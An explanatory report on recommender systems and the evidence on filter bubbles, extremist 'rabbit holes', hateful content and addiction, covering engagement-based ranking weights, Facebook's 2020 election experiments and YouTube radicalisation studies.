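# Filter bubbles, extreme content, hateful content and addiction as risks of recommender systems

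## How recommender systems work and what they are accused of

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with them. Recommender systems pick the posts at the top of a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube and almost everything on TikTok's For You page. Shops, music services and news apps use them too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommender systems, unlike search engines, don't need the user to ask for anything.

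Critics have long accused these systems of harming society as well as individual users. The charges researchers have studied longest are that recommenders isolate people from opposing views, lead them towards extreme material and spread hatred of other groups. Another charge, that feeds foster something like addiction, became central to regulation and litigation in 2026. All these charges depend on claims about how the software ranks content, a process that is simpler than its reputation suggests.

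### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. It works badly once people follow many accounts. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Platforms responded by ranking posts. Facebook was already doing this in 2010, with a hand-written formula that combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. Machine learning later replaced most of the formula.

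X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example because it has published much of its code. According to its documentation, the system first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers from across the site (X, 2026). To find the strangers' posts, it uses one neural network to turn the user's recent activity into a list of numbers and another to do the same for every post, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that are by blocked authors or contain muted words. For each remaining post, another model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a set of actions, which in May 2026 numbered fifteen and ranged from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author and reporting the post. Ranking engineers at several firms call the probability of a like "p-like", according to testimony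 published by MIT (2021).

The system combines the estimates into one number per post:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The system then sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company set the weights. Researchers use the term "engagement-based ranking" for ordering posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Platforms differ mainly in which actions they count. YouTube, for instance, has ranked by expected watch time since 2012, when it stopped ranking by clicks because doing so had filled the site with lurid thumbnails.

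The model estimates these probabilities from past behaviour, roughly from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves over half a million records. Even with this much data, the predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Recommenders do better in the aggregate, at finding posts that will appeal to very many people and at matching niche material to the few who will want it, which is the ability that matters for fringe content.

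Until recently, outsiders had to guess at X's weights. Researchers had complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the published code did little to explain how the platform works. X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on the Russian site SecurityLab. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

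Those weights are enough to show how an angry post can beat one that the user values more. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour explains how the flood-relief fund spent its money | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.150 |
| A stranger accuses the other party of wrecking the country | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.325 |

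The user is four times as likely to like the neighbour's post and, if someone asked, would call it the more worthwhile of the two. The stranger's post still gets more than double the score, because it provokes replies and the formula has no term for "worthwhile". Negative weights can reverse the result, though. If the model puts the chance that this user will report the angry post at one in 1,000, the penalty is 0.234 and the score drops to 0.091, below the neighbour's. The tipping point is a chance of about one in 1,300. So whether anger wins depends on the exact weights and on how well the model predicts rare events. (The weights multiply predictions about one viewer. They do not multiply counts, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong.)

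The weights also change over time. Mick, an X user who read the public code in late 2026, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like has a weight of 0.708 and that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72. The kinds of behaviour that count have changed too. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed that the formula did not appear to predict how long a user would pause over a post, arguing that people cannot help staring at trash they would never share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of attention a small positive weight.

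Facebook's history suggests that weights are hard to choose well. Drawing on internal documents, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that from 2017 the company counted every emoji reaction, including "angry", as worth five likes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" gained far more from the bonus, and that Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Both accounts can be true, because a reaction that is rare overall can still determine how widely the posts that attract it are shown.

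In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking formula around what it called meaningful social interactions. Its stated aim was to favour friends and family over media and brands, and it gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan thinks it "quite possible" that this change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but nobody outside the company can check. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but most critics make a weaker claim, and a ranking change could make feeds more divisive than they would otherwise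 have been without being the source of those divisions.

Platforms have very little data for ranking posts directly by value. They can record whether a user clicks or pauses on each post, but they get the user's considered opinion only through surveys. In early 2021, Facebook asked users which posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model on the answers and demoted the posts it classed as bad. Objectionable content fell, but people also opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

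### How a feed can narrow

The model learns from what users did with earlier recommendations, so a feed partly produces its own training data. A small calculation shows what can follow. Suppose a feed carries two topics, football and politics, in equal shares, and the user clicks on 60% of the football posts and 50% of the politics posts. After each round the system sets each topic's new share in proportion to its old share times its click rate. Football's share after one round is

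(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 54.5%

which is a fair picture of someone who slightly prefers football. But the next round starts from 54.5% and applies the same preference again. The ratio of football to politics grows by a factor of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 every time, so after *n* rounds it stands at 1.2ⁿ to 1. Football has about 86% of the feed after 10 rounds and 97% after 20. The user would still click on half of all politics posts, but now hardly sees any.

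Several things limit the loop. Through exploration, the system deliberately shows items whose appeal it does not yet know. If the feed in the example always splits a tenth of its space evenly between the topics, regardless of clicks, football's share levels off near 77%. Tastes also change, and once the user tires of football and the click rate drops below 50%, the drift reverses. People also have other sources, so a narrow feed doesn't necessarily mean that they see a narrow range of news.

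Real systems contain such brakes, partly because a monotonous feed is bad for business. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's August code can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and of the third by 0.4375, and a later step penalises posts that resemble others already chosen. How strong these brakes are in practice has to be measured. The two-topic example is a toy model and isn't evidence about any actual platform. It shows only that a mild preference and a reasonable-looking rule can produce a lopsided feed that neither users nor engineers want.

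### The four concerns

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, gave this narrowing its popular name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He argued that sites which guess what each person wants will surround that person with a private world of information, using a filter people neither choose nor see, and that this harms public debate. In his best-known example, two people searched Google for "BP" around the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. The journalist Jacob Weisberg soon repeated the exercise with five people of different politics and found only minor differences, none of them obviously ideological, but both tests are only anecdotal evidence.

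A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a user sees, caused by personalisation rather than by the user's deliberate choice. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause. A man who follows only left-wing accounts has selected his own news. If he also joins a discussion group where everybody agrees with him, he is in an echo chamber, whether the group meets online or in person. He is in a filter bubble if he follows accounts on both sides but the ranking stops showing him one side because he spends more time on posts from the other. All three situations can produce the same one-sided feed, so such a feed does not by itself support Pariser's claim. In practice the causes mix, because the ranking uses the user's own clicks, and some researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate them.

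Extreme content is material from the political or ideological fringe, including terrorist propaganda. Recommender systems are usually accused of leading users into rabbit holes, which are runs of recommendations that become more extreme, or more concentrated on one harmful theme, as the user watches. A rabbit hole differs from a filter bubble because a feed of only moderate newspapers with the same political leaning is narrow but not extreme, and a varied feed can still contain an extremist recruitment video.

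Hateful content attacks people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one. Only some of it is illegal, and what is illegal differs by country. The main worry is how many people it reaches, because a post can do damage by persuading thousands of people who never went looking for it, or by frightening the people it attacks. Those victims may not use the platform, so data on user satisfaction would not reveal the harm to them.

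Behavioural addiction is loss of control over an activity that continues despite harm, without any drug. Clinicians still dispute whether heavy social media use qualifies. The complaint is about how much people watch and whether they can stop, even if the content itself is harmless. It also extends beyond the recommender, because addictive design includes infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as personalised feeds. This matters for the law as well as for research, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for listed kinds of harm to society.

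Studies of bad content often seem to disagree when they have measured different things. Researchers who study extreme content commonly label the source. If they list a YouTube channel as far-right, for example, every video on it counts as extreme, even the harmless ones. To identify hateful content, people who know the language and its slurs have to judge each post against a platform's rules or a country's law. Toxicity is a measure of rudeness, which software usually scores from the wording alone. Out-group animosity is hostility towards the opposing political side, and to detect it a human rater or a language model has to work out who is attacking whom.

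Extremity, hate, toxicity and out-group animosity are different properties of content, so a ranking change could reduce one and leave the others unchanged, or even increase them. A calm essay in favour of expelling a minority is extreme and hateful, but would probably get a low toxicity score. A string of swear words about a referee is toxic but has none of the other properties. "The other party hates this country" expresses out-group animosity, but few hate-speech rules cover it, because most do not protect party supporters as such. Estimates of how common extreme content is also depend on whose viewing is counted. Extreme videos might make up a tiny fraction of everything people watch on a platform and still be most of what a few thousand of them watch.

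### How researchers test the claims

Any claim that a platform promotes something needs a comparison. Amplification is how much more exposure an item gets under a given ranking than under a stated baseline. If political posts fill 30% of a ranked feed and 20% of a chronological one, the ranking amplifies them by 50%. The chronological feed is the usual baseline in experiments, mostly because it is easy to define. It is not neutral, because it also favours accounts that are already popular, as Narayanan notes.

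Establishing cause is harder. Stray and colleagues warn that the effects of recommenders are difficult to separate from the effects of what users themselves post, watch and share across several platforms. Researchers have used three main study designs to address this problem, and each misses something.

An audit is an outside test of a recommender. Typically, researchers create automated accounts, known as sock puppets, make each one watch a scripted series of videos, and record what the system recommends next. Because the script fixes the accounts' behaviour, differences between their recommendations point to the recommender as the cause, provided the researchers hold other factors such as location and timing constant. However, a puppet that always clicks on the top suggestion doesn't behave like a real user, who may get bored or close the app. An audit can therefore establish that a path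 to extremist material exists, but not how many people follow it.

Browsing records show what real people did. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied the 2013 browsing histories of 50,000 regular news readers, selected from 1.2 million American users of a browser toolbar. Social media and search were associated with somewhat more ideological segregation, but people mostly read news by going directly to the sites of mainstream outlets they favoured. This is evidence against blaming recommenders for most one-sided reading, at least on desktop computers in 2013. But a browsing history seldom includes the recommendations that a person saw and ignored, and it cannot show what the same person would have read under another ranking. People who agree to have their browsing recorded may also be unusual.

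Randomised feed experiments directly test whether a ranking changes what users see, do and believe. Researchers randomly assign users to different rankings, such as the normal one and a chronological one, and compare the groups some weeks later. Since the groups differ only by chance, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the ranking. One limitation is that short experiments can miss long-term effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a test of a few weeks would have led to the wrong conclusion.

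A deeper limitation of feed experiments is that everyone else's feed stays the same. These experiments assume that each user's behaviour is independent of the others', and Narayanan argues that harms to society violate that assumption. If politicians become ruder because of ranking, they are ruder to both groups, so comparing the groups does not reveal the effect. Posts spreading between users cause the same problem. In one of Narayanan's simulations of a post passing through a network, a 10% cut in each user's chance of seeing it barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers cannot reveal a threshold like that. A finding of no effect is therefore good evidence about switching one person's feed over that period, but much weaker evidence about switching everyone's feed on the platform.

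Experiments usually report their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. For example, affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, often measured on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation of that gap is 25 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 2.5 points, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A result of "no effect" also has a margin of error. If the margin is 0.05 either way, the study rules out effects larger than 0.05 but not smaller ones. An average effect also doesn't show how the change is distributed. An average of 0.1 could mean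 that everybody shifts by 0.1, or that 5% of people shift by two full standard deviations and the rest do not change, which would be a very different result for anyone worried about extremism.

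## Facebook and the test of the filter bubble

Researchers have tested Pariser's claim more thoroughly on Facebook than on any other platform, often with the company's own data and staff. Pariser claimed that ranking removes opposing views from people's feeds and that people grow more partisan as a result. There is decent evidence that Facebook's ranking can filter out opposing news, although the effect is modest. The evidence that this makes people more partisan is much thinner.

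### Friends, ranking and clicks

In 2015, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic published the first large test, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They followed 226,000 stories about politics and world affairs over six months, among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it, so an opposing story for a liberal was one shared mostly by conservatives. The score describes a story's audience, which is not quite the same as its slant. A dry report on farm subsidies would count as conservative if mostly conservatives shared it.

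The researchers then measured how much of the news was opposing at each point on its way to the reader. The table uses the rounded figures from the team's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015). Some differ by a point from the figures in the paper.

| Share of news that came from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users got news from random others | 45% | 40% |
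| News their friends shared | 23% | 34% |
| News that appeared in their feeds | 22% | 33% |
| News they clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends make the largest difference, above all for liberals, and they make it before the software has ranked anything. Ranking takes off about one percentage point. The authors also put this as a relative chance. If a liberal's friends shared an opposing story, it was 8% less likely to reach the screen than a congenial one, and for conservatives the figure was 5%. Once a story was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was opposing, and conservatives 17%. (The editors' blurb in *Science* gives losses of 15% and 70%, which do not match the paper.)

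The paper concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing news more than algorithms do. Its figures support this for conservatives. For liberals, Facebook's ranking filtered out slightly more opposing news than their own clicking did, so the conclusion holds for them only if choosing friends counts as a choice about news.

Critics objected to the sample on the day of publication. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, pointed out that only 9% of adult American users stated their politics and that the researchers could place only 46% of those on a left–right scale. That leaves about 4% of users, before the study dropped people who logged in fewer than four days a week. People who state their politics on their profile probably treat political news differently from other people. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research*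 (2015) replied that the study's 10.1 million people made up 25% of active American adults on the site. The two percentages have different denominators, since 10.1 million is a quarter of about 40 million people, while at least 200 million Americans had used Facebook.

The paper acknowledges that its data could not describe the whole public. It reports that, within the sample, people with a weaker political affiliation had more opposing news at every stage. If the same is true of people who state no political affiliation, the study makes Facebook look more one-sided than it was for the average user.

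A more serious criticism concerned the study's comparison of the algorithm with users' choices. Christian Sandvig argued in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) that users choose only from what the ranking has already let through, so the two effects add up and neither excuses the other. He compared this to trying to show that smoking is less dangerous than mining by studying coal miners who smoke. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci added in Noema that links near the top of the feed get more clicks, so the ranking also influences what looks like choice, although the study did adjust its click figures for position.

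Users' choices also influence the ranking, so part of the 5% and the 8% reflects their own earlier clicks. The study varied neither the ranking nor the choices, so it cannot separate their effects.

A figure from 2014 also doesn't settle much about later years. The economist Callum Shaw used Meta's data for 2017 to 2019 to estimate homophily, here the tendency of news to reach people with the same politics as those who shared it, and found that it rose by 117% at the time of a ranking update. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because something else may have changed at the same time, but such a large rise suggests that ranking can matter more than the earlier figures imply.

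### Levy's subscription experiment

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports an experiment that the economist Ro'ee Levy ran on Facebook without the company's help. He recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. He offered a random third subscriptions to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and another third subscriptions to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Washington Times*. The rest got no offer. Those with an offer could subscribe to an outlet with one click on the ordinary "like" button, and about half subscribed to at least one. Facebook's ranking then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw. A browser extension recorded the feeds and news reading of 1,835 participants, and 17,635 answered a second survey about two months later.

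People read what appeared in their feeds, even from outlets they disagreed with. In the two weeks after the offer, the news sites that the two groups visited differed in average slant by 14% of the normal gap between liberals and conservatives. Feelings about the parties shifted slightly. People offered opposing outlets ended up 0.03 standard deviations less polarised than people offered outlets that shared their views, and the estimate for those who subscribed was 0.06. On the 100-point scale of affective polarisation, the gap narrowed by 0.58 and 0.96 points respectively. The same gap grew by between 3.83 and 10.52 points among Americans from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey sample. Opinions on political issues did not measurably change.

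These effects are small, fewer than half of the participants finished the survey, and the result on the 100-point scale is only weakly significant. In a 2018 experiment, by contrast, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow automated accounts that reposted opposing politicians and pundits, and found that this made them more polarised. Levy suggests that the results differ because opinion leaders are more irritating than news outlets, and because his participants could decline whatever annoyed them. If so, his result applies only to people who are willing to hear from the other side without being paid.

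Levy also worked out why participants saw fewer posts from opposing outlets than from congenial ones. He treated the number of posts as a product of three things:

posts seen = outlets subscribed to × each outlet's share of the feed × total posts in the feed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each subscribe to two outlets and scroll through 1,000 posts. One follows outlets that share their views, and the ranking gives each of these 1% of the feed. The other follows opposing outlets, which get 0.6% each. The first person sees 20 posts from their outlets and the second sees 12, though both follow two outlets. In the real data, the ranking accounted for the largest part of the gap between congenial and opposing news, but participants also subscribed to fewer of the opposing outlets. They also seem to have used Facebook a little less after being offered opposing outlets, which would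 give the company a commercial reason to filter such news.

This is the most direct evidence of a filter bubble on Facebook, because the user has asked for the outlet and the ranking holds back its posts. The ranking could do this without identifying anyone's politics, since it responds to past engagement. The effect grew slightly over time, as it would if participants kept scrolling past their new outlets. Among people who got no offer and had picked all their outlets themselves, the feed was no more one-sided than the subscriptions. Levy explains that people who seek out an opposing outlet unprompted really want to read it. The ranking may therefore mostly filter out opposing news that people are only mildly interested in.

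Levy roughly estimates that the gap in people's feelings towards the parties would shrink by 3.94 points if Facebook showed them equal amounts of news from both sides, but by only 0.24 to 0.62 points if their feeds were as mixed as the news they read elsewhere. The smaller estimate is the better guide to how much Facebook adds to polarisation, because few people read an even mix of news anywhere.

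### The 2020 election studies

The largest tests took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, Facebook's owner, worked with 17 outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. The researchers could analyse data on nearly all American users and change the feeds of those who consented. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) sets out the designs. Meta said it could not restrict the findings, but its staff helped shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

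Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), observed what people saw without changing it. They tracked 640,000 political news links among 208 million American adults from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. For each link, they compared the people who could have seen it, those who saw it, and those who clicked, reacted or shared. Their segregation index for the news sites people saw was about 0.35, which means that the sites the average conservative saw had an audience 35 percentage points more conservative than the sites the average liberal saw (70% versus 35%, for example). Segregation increased at each step from what people could have seen to what they engaged with. Both ranking and sharing contribute to this increase, and the data do not cleanly separate their effects.

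News from pages and groups was far more segregated than news from friends. Bakshy and colleagues had counted only stories that friends shared, so they missed the most one-sided part of the site. Many more sites and stories had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one, and conservatives made up most of the audience for stories that Meta's fact-checkers rated false.

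*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, examined whether one-sided feeds make people more partisan. Like-minded sources, meaning friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning, supplied most of what users saw, but only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from them. The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources, political or not, lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group.

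The group saw about a third less content from like-minded sources, along with fewer uncivil posts and less misinformation. Posts from the other side did not increase by as much, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning. The researchers detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they had said in advance they would measure, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' view that the results "challenge popular narratives blaming social media echo chambers" for the problems of American democracy. The intervention was weak, which likely explains part of the result. Politics and news were a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, and Facebook was only one of their sources of information about a campaign that was hard to avoid.

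In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random part of a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, over the same three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Participants with the normal Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the change reduced their time by about a fifth. (Iyer gives the fall as 73%, apparently through a misreading of the first of these figures.) Users with chronological feeds spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

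Facebook's ranked feed contained a larger share of content from opposing sources than the chronological feed did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ranking cut people off from the other side. Opposing sources supplied 20.7% of the ranked feed and 18.7% of the chronological one, while like-minded sources supplied 53.7% and 48.1%. Ranking therefore increased the share of opposing sources by 11% and that of like-minded sources by 12%. It favoured sources with a clear leaning, on either side, over moderate and mixed ones, and left the balance between the sides almost unchanged. Levy's result is compatible with this because he looked at news outlets that people had just subscribed to, whereas these percentages cover all content from friends, pages and groups, most of it not political.

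On Facebook, the chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed, but only about half as much uncivil content. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, knowledge of the news or turnout. In other experiments in the project, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, or paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. These changes also had little effect on political attitudes.

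Three months of a different feed did not make Americans less partisan, but this does not show that ranking never made them more partisan. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, accordingly interpreted the studies as showing the limits of changing feeds as a remedy. The participants had used a ranked Facebook feed for years, and any effects it had on them may last longer than the three months of the study. On X, effects of the ranked feed persisted after users returned to the chronological one, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The Facebook participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds throughout, which is the usual limitation of such experiments.

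### The emergency measures

For part of the experiment, the normal feed included some of the 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Facebook introduced around the election, which were meant to push down false claims of voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Meta data set to count how often people viewed links to trustworthy and untrustworthy news sites. The untrustworthy share fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, a period that overlaps with the last seven weeks of the experiment. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking suppresses misinformation, when the company had temporarily used a stricter version.

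A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that the criticism makes the original finding smaller but does not reverse it. The original study found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut the share in the ranked feed by 24% for the whole experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, the share under the ordinary ranking would still have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). In fact, the measures can have affected at most about 51 of the 91 days. The 24% is also uncertain, because the amount of election misinformation in circulation was changing at the same time. Bagchi and colleagues suspect that other results of the experiment may not replicate either, but they measured only news quality and have no data on how one-sided the feeds were or what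 participants thought of the other party.

The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, that their paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. It is less clear how much they knew about Facebook's changes during the study. In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them.

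The episode exposed a weakness in experiments of this kind. Although academics register their plans before they start, a platform can change the ranking they are testing without registering anything. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had.

### Averages and heavy users

In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a later paper from the project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much content people saw from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This content made up 1.1% of the median Facebook user's feed, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all of it. Among the most exposed 2.5% of users, close to six million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts that came from pages and groups.

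For three months, the researchers removed posts from these sources for half of nearly 16,000 consenting users, which cut exposure by about 70%. None of ten outcomes changed, including belief in false claims and polarisation. Even the heaviest consumers showed no change, although the estimates for them are less precise. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, lists the study's weak points. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, so falsehoods they missed were treated as trustworthy. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw in a day. The emergency measures were also in force for part of the experiment.

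Facebook has also changed since 2020. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the researchers behind the study say that exposure to falsehoods could now rise considerably. Nobody can repeat their experiment there, because it relied on fact-checkers' verdicts that no longer exist. Other experiments inside the platform look unlikely. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a notice of a commentary by Tucker and Jenny Allen, complains that such work generally needs the platform's cooperation and rarely gets it. The best evidence on how Facebook's ranking affects political attitudes therefore still dates from one American election.

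### Browsing, search and the matter of definition

Outside Facebook, people's choices again seem to affect what they read more than ranking does. In the browsing study by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, most reading came from direct visits to favoured sites. Social media and search were associated with a wider ideological distance between readers, but also with more reading from the other side. Both can happen if, for example, someone who directly visits only one centre-left newspaper also reads a dozen articles from further left and two from the right through social media. Her average moves left, but she also sees more conservative news than before. Levy's later browsing data, from 2017 and 2018, also showed that the news sites people reached through Facebook were more segregated than those they reached in other ways.

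In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news...*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on Google Search. Around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they had volunteers install a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them and the pages they visited. In both years, the volunteers chose more partisan and more unreliable news than Google showed them. This is evidence against Pariser's original claim, which used Google as its main example. It is less informative about feeds, because a search starts from words the user typed.

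Further studies have not produced agreement. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) mentions a Google Scholar search that returned over 800,000 publications on social media since 2020. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles and found that the results tended to depend on the method. Studies that map who is connected to whom usually find echo chambers, while studies that record what people are exposed to, or that ask about all the media they use, usually don't.

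The Meta papers studied one platform in one autumn but reached different results because they measured different things. González-Bailón and colleagues looked at links to political news, which made up 3.9% of what users saw, and found two largely separate audiences. Nyhan and colleagues looked at everything in the feed and found that most people were not in an extreme echo chamber. Neither result is wrong, but a journalist could cite either one as evidence of "what people see on Facebook".

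The review also found that the research focused heavily on the United States. News from the other side is fairly easy to identify in a two-party system, but in a country with six parties, researchers would have to decide what counts as opposing news before they could measure how much of it users didn't see.

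## YouTube and the path to extremist videos

The main worry about YouTube is the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead someone from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Researchers who recorded what people watched after 2019 found that this rarely happened and that most views of extremist videos came from people who already subscribed to such channels. There is much less evidence about earlier years, when this worry first arose.

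### The accusation and the 2019 change

In March 2018 Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She reported that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. She suggested that the software had learned that people keep watching if the next video is more extreme than the last.

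Tufekci admitted that evidence was hard to get. She cited Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, whose program collected the recommendations that followed searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, on the blog Noahpinion, objects that these recommendations mostly favoured whichever candidate Chaslot had searched for, which is bias but not extremism. Reason (2022) quotes a 2018 Daily Beast headline that called the algorithm a "far-right radicalization factory". It also quotes Kevin Roose's account in the *New York Times* of a story he had heard in countless versions, about an aimless young man who visits YouTube for direction or distraction and falls for far-right creators.

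Such a story is typical only if recommendations become more extreme as people watch, people follow them, and the videos change what people believe. Most studies test only one of these steps, so a study that confirms one and a study that refutes another can both be right.

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The videos stayed on the site. The company later said that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%, and then reported a 70% fall for recommendations of channels that the viewer did not subscribe to. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) note that nobody had independently checked these figures against data on what people watched. The 70% figure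 also leaves out recommendations to subscribers, who do most of the watching on extremist channels.

### Channels, comments and anonymous visitors

Researchers had studied the subject before the press covered it. In *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2015) sorted far-right channels in English and German into categories and examined what YouTube recommended alongside their videos, some of which broke hate-speech laws in certain countries. A person who opened a far-right video was likely to be recommended more of the same, and after a few clicks could be shown little else. The study shows how someone might get stuck watching far-right videos, but because it started from such videos, it doesn't show how people first reach them.

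*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined how people come to watch extremist videos. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "intellectual dark web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but disavows them, and the "alt-right" openly promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 media channels for comparison. They could not see who watched which videos, so they used 72 million comments by about six million people as a substitute.

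They picked out people who had so far commented only on channels in the two milder groups, then checked whether the same people later commented on alt-right channels. Of those picked in 2017 whom they could still track in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, had done so. Among people who had commented only on media channels, under 5% had. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups.

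This is good evidence that part of the alt-right's audience came from milder channels, but it does not show what moved them. Between May and July 2019 the researchers also collected YouTube's recommendations and simulated a viewer who followed five of them at random. The simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when starting from an alt-lite channel and following the channels recommended on channel pages. With recommended videos, which are what most people click on, the rate was about once in 2,000. Even the lower rate is too high, because four-fifths of the video recommendations on alt-lite channels led to videos outside the data, which the simulation ignored.

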